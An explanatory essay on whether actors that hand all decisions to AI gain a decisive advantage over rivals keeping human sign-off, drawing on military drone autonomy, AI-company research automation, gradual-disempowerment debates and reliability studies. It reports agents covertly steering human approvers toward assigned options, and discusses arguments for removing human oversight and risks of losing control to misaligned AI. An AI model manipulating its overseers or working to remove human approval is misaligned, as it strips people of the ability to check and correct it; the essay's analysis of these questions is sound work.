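# Does an actor that hands all decisions to AI gain a decisive advantage over rivals that keep human approval?

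## What full delegation means and what would count as a decisive advantage

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as editing code, placing orders or steering a drone, whereas a chatbot only returns answers. Organisations that run agents must decide which actions need a person's approval, and competitors can decide differently. For example, two AI developers might have the same model, the same chips and the same number of agents. At one, an engineer must approve every change an agent makes to the company's code, and a committee must approve every large training run (the weeks of computation that produce a new model) and every release. The other company has removed these steps. One agent writes the code, another checks it and adds it to the product, and when the test results pass a threshold, the agents start the next training run, whatever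 the hour.

Human sign-off means that a person must agree before an AI system's decision takes effect. Under full delegation, AI systems decide, act and check their own work with no human sign-off at any step. A restrained rival is a competitor that has comparable AI but keeps human sign-off on some or all decisions. Under selective sign-off, for instance, it keeps approval only for decisions that are costly, hard to reverse or unusual. A restrained rival defects, in the game theory sense, if it switches to full delegation while others still keep human sign-off.

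The assumption that both sides own the same AI is more realistic than it looks, because the same machine can often run with or without human approval. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone, which is made by the American arms maker Anduril and can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. Design and operating procedure together keep the approval step in place, so an army could probably drop it without acquiring better AI.

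### Three arrangements of human involvement

Military writers have the most settled vocabulary for delegation, which describes a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select a target but uses force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon uses force without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes.

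Ukraine uses the first two arrangements side by side. Its Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The Octopus interceptor, a drone that destroys incoming Russian drones, fires within fractions of a second under rules that people set beforehand, without a person approving each interception.

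It is less certain whether anyone has fielded an AI weapon that operates with no person involved. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike a target with no operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", so the disagreement may be partly about words. Weapons that act without a person's decision are older than modern AI. Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*, a report for the news agency AFP, quote a French analyst who counts the landmine among them because it explodes when someone steps on it. AI adds the ability to choose a target that nobody specified in advance.

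Full delegation corresponds to a human out of the loop. Human supervision is an intermediate case, in which decisions no longer need a person's approval but a person still checks the work and can override it.

A weapon that the US Department of Defense calls autonomous may still have a human on the loop, so possessing one does not prove full delegation. The department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop.

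A single approval can cover many shots. The directive lets an operator select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not enemy tanks in general. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. A person approved an attack on the formation, but arguably not attacks on individual tanks. The same difficulty would arise in a company whose manager approves an agent's plan and never sees the steps.

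Approval can also become a formality. At 12,000 possible targets a week, Avengers would produce one every 50 seconds around the clock, and The Cipher Brief asks when validating them becomes a rubber stamp. A person must still approve each strike, but may exercise little judgment in doing so. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a person's approval of each use. This standard has no agreed definition, and the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague.

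The loop is a rather coarse picture of a company, since a research organisation makes thousands of decisions that vary greatly in importance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, splits the delegation of AI research into three parts. Execution is the work itself, such as writing code and generating training data. Review is watching the agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making is choosing research questions and authorising consequential steps, such as a costly training run or a release. The report defines delegation as complete when agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". The company that removed its approvals in the opening example is close to complete delegation, although its managers may still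 choose what it works on.

### Two comparisons

Discussions of delegation often confuse the comparison between AI and no AI with the comparison between unsupervised and supervised AI. Suppose a piece of engineering takes people 100 hours without AI. Agents with an engineer's sign-off finish it in 12 hours, and agents alone finish it in 10. A company that delegates fully can truthfully report that it works ten times as fast as people did without AI, but it finishes only two hours sooner than a rival that requires sign-off.

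To put this generally, let *N* be an organisation's result without AI, *S* its result with supervised AI, and *U* its result with the same AI unsupervised. Then

*U* − *N* = (*S* − *N*) + (*U* − *S*)

The left side is the whole gain from adopting AI and letting it run alone. A rival that keeps human approval already gets *S* − *N*, so it gives up only *U* − *S*. This difference is the edge, the net gain in speed, cost or results that full delegation gives over supervised use of the same AI. It is net because removing a person can also do harm. If removing the engineer saves two hours but lets through a fault that takes five hours to repair, the edge is negative. Losses to an opponent who has learned to trick the system also count against the edge, as does business lost because customers distrust an unsupervised supplier. The edge can be large where approval is a bottleneck, the slow step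 that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become.

The gain from automating work is easily confused with the gain from removing human approval, as a drone crew shows. According to CSIS, three to six people operate one small attack drone in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that replaces the pilot and the sensor operator would save a great deal of labour, and an army that keeps human approval could have all of that saving, because neither of them approves the attack. Its disadvantage against a rival that delegates everything is only what it loses by leaving that decision to the commander.

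The same is largely true of speed. The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and AI target identification have cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from days to minutes. People still validate the targets that Avengers finds, so an army that keeps human approval can evidently get a good part of this gain. Full delegation would cut the time further, from minutes to seconds, in cases where seconds matter.

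Any advantage from removing human approval is hard to observe because real competitors seldom differ in that alone. According to CSIS, Russia has delegated more to its V2U drone than Ukraine has to its own drones. But Ukraine has Delta, a system that combines information from drones, sensors and reports into one picture of the battlefield, and Russian military theorists name it as a Ukrainian advantage. If one side did better in a given month, the result would not isolate the effect of removing human approval.

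### From a small edge to a decisive advantage

An edge works like a difference in speed, and it builds up into a lead, which is how far one competitor is ahead of another in time or capability. If the fully delegating company produces a new model every nine weeks and its restrained rival every ten, after 90 weeks it has finished ten models and the rival nine. The rival needs another ten weeks to finish its tenth, so the lead is ten weeks. This assumes that both speeds stay constant and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, technology and methods also spread from the leader to others through copying, purchase, theft or publication, a process called diffusion.

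The possible outcomes run from a small edge to a decisive advantage, and they differ in what the restrained rivals can still do.

| Outcome | Position of the restrained rivals | For a firm | For a military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edge | They compete on nearly equal terms | Slightly lower costs or earlier releases | Somewhat faster strikes |
| Temporary lead | They fall behind and then catch up | A product that nobody else can sell for some months | A weapon that works until the enemy copies or counters it |
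| Lasting lead | They stay behind but can still block the leader | The largest market share for years | Superiority that an opponent's deterrent or allies hold in check |
| Decisive advantage | They can neither catch up nor stop the leader | Control of the market | The power to defeat or disarm opponents who cannot prevent it |

An advantage is decisive only if rivals can neither catch up nor stop the holder from getting its way. Strong claims about leads often concern only whether rivals can catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites an investor presentation in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If true, this would be a lasting lead, but it would give a firm a decisive advantage only if the firm could also set prices and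 terms that neither competitors nor new entrants could undo. Even then, the firm would control a market but remain subject to courts and governments.

The term came from a much more extreme setting. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He asked whether the frontrunner in building a machine far more intelligent than people would gain one. The holder could then establish what he calls a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its supremacy.

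Later writers have also set a high standard for decisive advantage. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. A state that could devastate its rivals but would be devastated in return has no decisive advantage over them.

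When applied to states, the term now means overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world, according to Amadori and colleagues. The believers whose views they survey expect the leading power to be able to neutralise its adversaries' defences cheaply and to stop their AI programmes by force or threat. A military advantage can also be decisive in a narrower sense, within one theatre and against one opponent. An army whose drones dominate a battlefield may win that campaign even though its nuclear-armed enemy can still refuse its wider demands.

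Bostrom's frontrunner also has an AI that its rivals lack. If rivals that keep human sign-off have equally good AI, the actor that delegates fully starts without that advantage, and any decisive advantage would have to come from *U* − *S*, the difference that sign-off makes.

### How far delegation had gone by the end of 2026

Agents do most of the execution inside the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, they write more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's own systems. Review is also becoming automated, with monitors examining the agents' activity and people checking a small selection of what the monitors flag. According to Pistillo and colleagues, decision-making is the least automated part, with people still setting the higher-level directions and chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees making the consequential go/no-go decisions. Their report's summary contains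 a stronger claim, that agents increasingly make safety assessments and deployment decisions. They infer this from the growing share of work that AI "leads" at Anthropic, but people still approve the output of that work. All of these findings depend on what the companies choose to disclose. The companies expect agents to take over the whole process between 2027 and 2028.

Full autonomy remains rare in armed forces. The Cipher Brief finds that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for narrower functions, such as the final approach to a target or navigation through jamming. Accounts of American practice conflict. In July, Just Security found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon without human control, but in November Rabechault and Zamora wrote that analysts had noted the use of autonomous weapons in American attacks on Iran. Both describe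 such weapons as outside normal practice. Official positions still call for a human role. France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits partially autonomous ones. A British minister told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

Civilian and administrative rules set similar limits. Pentagon software teams may use AI to write code, but guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function, as the news site MeriTalk reports in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. MeriTalk's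 *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a recently revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive this prohibition, or any of the directive's other requirements, where law and government-wide policy allow.

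## The case that full delegation wins

Most writers who argue that full delegation wins think it would end badly. They predict that competitors will remove people from decisions to gain an advantage, and that anyone who refuses will fall behind. This prediction rests on five premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| People are the slowest step | Empirical. AI companies report it for parts of their own work |
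| Keeping them costs more as AI improves | Arithmetic, on the assumption that AI keeps getting faster and human approval does not |
| A competitor that removes them gains on balance | Empirical, but supported by examples more than measurements. It assumes that errors, exploitation and lost trust cost less than the time saved |
| The gains pay for further gains | A forecast. It assumes that returns do not shrink and that rivals cannot quickly copy the leader |
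| Restrained rivals lose their place or follow | Assumed. It needs harsh competition, and no law or agreement that protects restraint |

### Why the human step becomes more expensive

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued against a safety proposal called tool AI, under which every AI would only advise, and people would approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used Google Maps to illustrate the idea in 2011. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive it.

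Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. The better the algorithm becomes, the more its owner gains by replacing the person. At some point it may be profitable to replace the person with an AI that is worse in most respects but much faster or cheaper. Firms could therefore delegate a decision well before AI can match people at making it.

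A human approver may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and the human picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes just misclicks. Human players now mostly help by preparing openings. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because the rules determine who won and a program can practise against itself without limit. Neither is true when a company decides whether to release a product.

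Approvers may also lose the ability to correct the AI, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation stop learning the roads. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each AI agent was covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. A supporter of delegation could conclude that human approval adds delay and very little judgment, although without any human choice the agents' bias would presumably have prevailed every time. The report recommends testing approvers with deliberately flawed proposals and publishing how many they reject.

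Pistillo and colleagues also argue that the incentive to delegate grows, because each further step towards full delegation gives a greater speed-up than the last. Suppose a research cycle consists of one day of work by agents and four human approvals that take a week each, 29 days in all. Removing the approvals one at a time shortens the cycle to 22 days, then 15, 8 and finally 1. Each removal saves seven days, but the first makes the cycle about a third faster and the last makes it eight times as fast. A company that has removed three approvals therefore has the most to gain from removing the fourth, which is probably the one it considered most important.

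This depends on the agents' own part of the cycle being short. If the cycle also includes a 59-day training run, removing the last approval shortens it from 67 days to 60, a gain in speed of about 12 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim applies only where people are the slowest remaining step.

### Agents, tools and approval

Gwern also claims that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next will learn more than one that receives whatever people give it. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, meaning a system that only answers questions. An agent can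 choose to only answer questions too, so it can match any tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and that it operates for long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses.

Even if this is right, it gives full delegation little advantage over a restrained rival, which also uses agents. The rival can let a program play Go against itself all night without anyone approving the moves, and require approval only for what the program does in the outside world. The same applies to one of Gwern's commercial examples. YouTube replaced software that predicted the next video a user would watch with software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. The project's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two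 years. Nobody had been approving the old recommendations one by one, so the improvement came from a better kind of AI, not from removing a human step. Gwern's point about intelligence favours full delegation only where an AI has to learn by taking real-world actions that a person would have delayed or refused.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many copies of a system failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. He also expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", so evidence from each field is needed to judge the net gain from removing human approval.

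### Selection among firms and states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single processes to whole societies. The term means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work these systems need, without any AI having to seize power. Competition is the main cause. As AI comes to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, firms will have to give it authority as well as tasks. Firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. The paper's summary makes a stronger claim: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

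This is an argument from selection. It requires only that firms differ in how much they delegate and that the firms delegating more earn more, whether or not anyone believes delegation is good. Investors then move money to those firms, competitors imitate them, and cautious firms shrink. A manager who sees the danger can refuse to delegate more, but another firm will then take the business.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that legal limits on replacing people with AI can weaken, because companies that profit from replacement can spend part of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Firms that expect AI to take over a task also stop training people to do it. A firm that keeps human approval could then struggle to find staff competent to judge the AI's work.

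Much of this concerns replacing human labour with AI, which a rival that keeps human approval can also do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert needs years of training. The rival is therefore limited by its human approvers, whom it cannot copy. Pistillo and colleagues describe a company whose staff can examine about 50 cases a week and which receives 5,000 alerts at once. The backlog would take almost two years to clear. Reviewers with too much to read must either approve work without checking it properly or pass the review to other AI systems, so a company can drift into full delegation simply by running more agents.

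Selection also takes longer when delegation gives a smaller edge. A firm with loyal customers or large reserves can survive slightly higher costs for years. If the edge is small, new technology may change how firms compete before the restrained firm has fallen far behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition favors delegation, but they don't estimate how strongly.

### An opponent at machine speed

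In war, full delegation could win without gradual selection, because a single lost engagement may be decisive. Suppose one army's drones choose and strike a target in two seconds, while the opposing army needs a minute for an officer to approve each strike. The faster army can act thirty times before its opponent acts once. Its actions also change the situation the officer is judging, so the target may have moved or fired by the time approval arrives. The slower army would have to drop human approval or find a defence that does not need it.

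Gwern thought that armed forces would give way to this pressure. He writes that the US Air Force could not recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational demands were slowly turning the pilots it had into rubber stamps. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Seven years later, full autonomy was still rare in armed forces, but the Ukrainian interceptors show that people had already given up approving each action where fractions of a second mattered.

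Kulveit and colleagues make a wider claim about states. They suggest that countries which rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that give more power to AI, and that moving first would bring advantages in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. This claim extends well beyond drones, to decisions where the time taken for approval may matter little. An army may spend weeks preparing an offensive, so a general who takes an hour to authorise it hardly slows it down. The claim also doesn't separate the effect of requiring human approval from the other effects of relying on people.

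### The first company to automate AI research

Reinvestment is most direct in AI research, because a company with better research agents builds a better model sooner, and that model supplies its next research agents. The leader's research would speed up with each model, so its lead could grow at an increasing rate, from a few weeks to months and then to one that no rival could close. If human approval is what slows this cycle, a company that requires it for even a short period could fall far behind.

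Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back is most damaging where an early lead could become permanent. They say that AI companies expect this, and quote Anthropic's prediction that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic profits if investors believe this forecast, and the researchers quote no other company in support of it. People still make the consequential decisions at the leading companies, so nobody has yet observed a fully delegated research cycle.

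A company that keeps human approval also uses AI to speed up its research. Full delegation therefore produces a decisive lead only if approval slows each research cycle substantially and the gain doesn't spread to rivals in the meantime. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues mention, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was choosing the direction. If that choice takes an afternoon and the experiments run for weeks, delegating it too would barely shorten the project.

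Computing power may matter more than talent or fast decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company staffed by all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than companies make today. If a shortage of chips is what limits a company's progress, removing human approval would speed it up very little.

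### Whether the people in charge would give up control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, objects to the conclusion that competition would disempower everyone. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost their own power. He assumes their AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what its users intend. Truthful AI advisers would then warn them of the danger, and they would have strong selfish reasons to listen. They would also still own the capital and hold the formal offices.

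Davidson thinks these people could probably reach an agreement. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each party does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. When the parties meet repeatedly, each can punish a breach, so cooperation can become stable. There are few leading states and companies, governments can regulate the companies, and AI might help negotiate and enforce a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

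Davidson's objection leaves the commercial case for full delegation largely intact. He writes that he could compete by letting his AIs make as much money as possible with no oversight at all, and that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. An owner can approve nothing and still keep the profits and the power to change the AI's instructions. The objection even strengthens the commercial case, because owners who expect to remain in control have less reason to insist on approving decisions. But it weakens the claim that owners have no choice but to delegate, since leaders who can coordinate to save their own power could also coordinate to keep humans making some decisions.

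One of the paper's authors, replying in the comments on Davidson's notes, argued that competition can override self-interest even among people who see what is coming. Some leaders will accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Each one who accepts puts pressure on the others, because a leader who wants long-run influence must first stay "solvent" in the short run. Cooperation also requires dividing its benefits, and there may be no division that all parties consider fair. The same author expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition could stop people from using a solution to the alignment problem even after it was found.

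Kulveit disputed the assumption that a few dozen people control states and large companies. He argued that a person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution, and that AI systems built to serve the institution may not serve that person. As an example, he said the British government still does many things in the monarch's name, though the monarch has little say in them. Another commenter answered that kings lost their powers through rebellion, execution and the fear of both, which hardly resembles a gradual loss that nobody resisted.

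Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of influential people who distrust one another. Each country could ask its AI to check that a rival's AI would keep an agreement, but the check would require access to the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, and in the comments he accepted that ordinary competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI. He remained unsure how much harm would follow if the AI never sought power, because people might still coordinate and take control back.

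## The case that restraint costs little

Critics of full delegation rarely deny that people are slow, but they doubt that an organisation gains on balance by removing them from decisions, or that the gain becomes a lead its rivals cannot close. Some cite the harm errors cause, and others cite the value of human judgment or how easily rivals copy a leader.

### Errors that cancel the speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the commercial argument for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it mainly because doing so is profitable. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they predict. Companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start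 to finish, which makes a system harder to understand and correct. Narayanan and Kapoor think this added risk will discourage companies from giving up too much control.

They also think that speed seldom decides the outcome. They treat chess as an exception, because most work does not depend on fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where work does depend on these, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

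Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which by their account had the most cautious safety culture, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that carelessness helped cause these failures. However, none of these companies had a person approve each driving decision, so the example compares careful with careless deployment, and only at a handful of firms. Cruise also lost its licence through regulation, not market competition.

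Market competition discourages errors only when customers can see them and the company has to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, for example in American meatpacking, mining and early aviation, until regulation made them bear the cost. Social media companies still largely avoid that cost, because harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm.

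A newer paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested how dependable agents are, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks, such as web research and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks that included refunds and changes to bookings. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions. An agent that succeeded in a share *p* of its attempts at a task received a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random.

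Over 24 months of releases, AI agents' overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely noticeable on general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the same request was worded differently. But the newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely.

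These results support the claim that more capable AI does not automatically become dependable enough to work alone, but they provide less evidence about whether full delegation is advantageous. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor may score no better. They also did not measure how many of the mistakes a human reviewer would have caught.

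Reviewers also make errors, which reduce the value of review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the mistakes but wrongly overturns 10 good decisions, so review prevents a net 20 errors. If each error costs $1,000, review is worthwhile if the reviewer's time and the delay cost less than $20,000. If a better agent gets only 10 decisions wrong, the same reviewer catches six of them and still overturns about 10 good decisions, so review adds about four errors. The argument from errors therefore fails once AI is sufficiently more reliable than its reviewers, unless the mistakes they catch are much more expensive than the ones they cause.

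Kapoor and Narayanan have come closer to accepting that agents can work alone. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not make clear whether people had approved, restarted or fixed anything during the run. The five still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

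### Judgment as the scarce resource

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in the journal *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a military argument for keeping people involved in decisions. They treat AI as a tool for prediction, meaning the use of data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher. A decision also needs judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for the goods that people use with it. In the same way, as AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable.

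To illustrate, suppose software gives a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher and a 10 per cent chance that it is a bus. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a bus. An attack is worthwhile if

0.9*B* > 0.1*C*

or, in other words, if destroying a bus is less than nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good. Better software can sharpen the probabilities, but the ratio of *C* to *B* is a political and moral choice. An army that finds ten times as many vehicles has to make that choice ten times as often.

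Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation works best where data are good and aims are clear, as in routine administration. An army with clear aims but poor data may automate too early. When the data are good but the aims are hard to settle, people and machines need to work together. Opponents will also try to corrupt the data and confuse the judgment that an army's AI depends on. For these reasons, they expect wars with AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction rather than the fast robotic campaigns and sudden shifts in power that others predict.

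The argument shows that somebody has to exercise judgment, but not that they must do it at the moment of decision. A commander can set the acceptable ratio of *C* to *B* before a battle, and software can then apply it to every vehicle without further approval, much as Ukraine's Octopus interceptor follows preset rules. Human sign-off helps only when circumstances change in ways the rules do not cover, for instance when ceasefire talks begin and a previously useful strike would wreck them.

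This case for restraint would fail if people could state their aims completely in advance, or if AI could infer them well enough in new situations. The second possibility is more plausible now than when Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2022, because companies have since begun to use agents based on language models, which can act on vague instructions.

### Leads that rivals can close

An actor that hands all decisions to AI may gain a real advantage but fail to keep it. Two papers from 2025 make this argument against the related policies of racing to build more powerful AI and abolishing safety regulation. Neither paper is about human approval, but an actor might drop it for the same reason, to gain a lasting lead.

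*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that a state should race to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to control AGI could dominate the others. The paper argues that AI may instead improve in many small steps, none of which gives a state power over a rival one step behind. A state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture.

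The paper casts doubt on whether anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. Catching up with the frontier may be easier than advancing it, because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. States can also steal a model. The paper rates AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 out of 5, and only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A state that still feared domination could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

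The paper presents the incentives in a table of payoffs, where only their order matters. It starts with the payoffs as those who favour racing see them, then lowers one to account for the risk of catastrophe and another to account for doubt about a decisive advantage.

| What the actor and its rival do | Payoff to the actor, according to supporters of racing | After counting catastrophic risks | After doubting a decisive advantage |
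|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the actor races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the two changes, racing is better whatever the rival does. After them, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so the table alone does not justify restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the actor does, so that racing yields 1. If the rival races with probability *q* when the actor holds back, restraint yields 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. The exact threshold means little, but the calculation shows how much the argument depends on rivals responding to restraint.

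Rivals are less likely to react to an actor dropping human approval than to a country building huge data centres. They can see the data centres, but they may not be able to tell whether a company's engineers still approve its agents' work. An actor could therefore drop approval secretly without provoking anyone, and an actor that kept it could not easily prove that it had.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions behind it: that leads last, that rules slow innovation substantially and that the extra speed makes a country safer. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules can speed up development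 by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

His point about rules applies only partly to human approval. A clear safety standard can spare a company legal uncertainty about what it may build. A requirement that an engineer approve every change mostly adds delay, unless it also catches mistakes or reassures customers. His point about short leads applies better, because rivals can copy a model no matter how its developer made it. Kapoor and Narayanan also write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that hostile states can match the most advanced AI within months.

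Copying limits how large a lead can grow. In the earlier example, the fully delegating company gained about a week on its restrained rival with each model. If the rival could copy any model within 26 weeks, the lead would stop growing at 26 weeks. This limit would not hold if the leader could prevent theft and keep others from using its model, or if each model sped up the next so much that a copy was obsolete when it arrived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might improve security and accelerate its own development, but they reply that very fast development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human actor would hold the advantage. Even a short lead could be decisive if the leader used it to disarm its rivals before they caught up.

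### Approval only for key decisions

A middle view is that a rival can keep most of the gain by requiring human approval only where it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor largely take this view. Like Gwern, they do not defend human approval of every action, which they say usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. They consider it an extreme form of oversight and propose less burdensome controls.

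A company can give each agent access only to the files and tools it needs, and design its systems so that people can reverse what agents do. Automatic circuit breakers can halt work when a measurement passes a safety limit. Monitoring software can watch the rest, and agents can refer decisions to a person when they are unsure or the stakes are high. People would then need to approve only a small share of decisions. In the earlier formula, *S* should be the result of the best supervised arrangement, so *U* − *S* may be small even where requiring human approval for every decision would be ruinous.

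Requiring human approval for only some decisions can save most of the time spent on approvals and still leave a company much slower than a rival that delegates everything. In the research cycle described earlier, a company that kept only one of the four week-long approvals would take eight days, while a rival that kept none would take one. If the company could make its remaining decision in a day, its cycle would shrink to two days, and the one-day difference would hardly matter next to a long training run.

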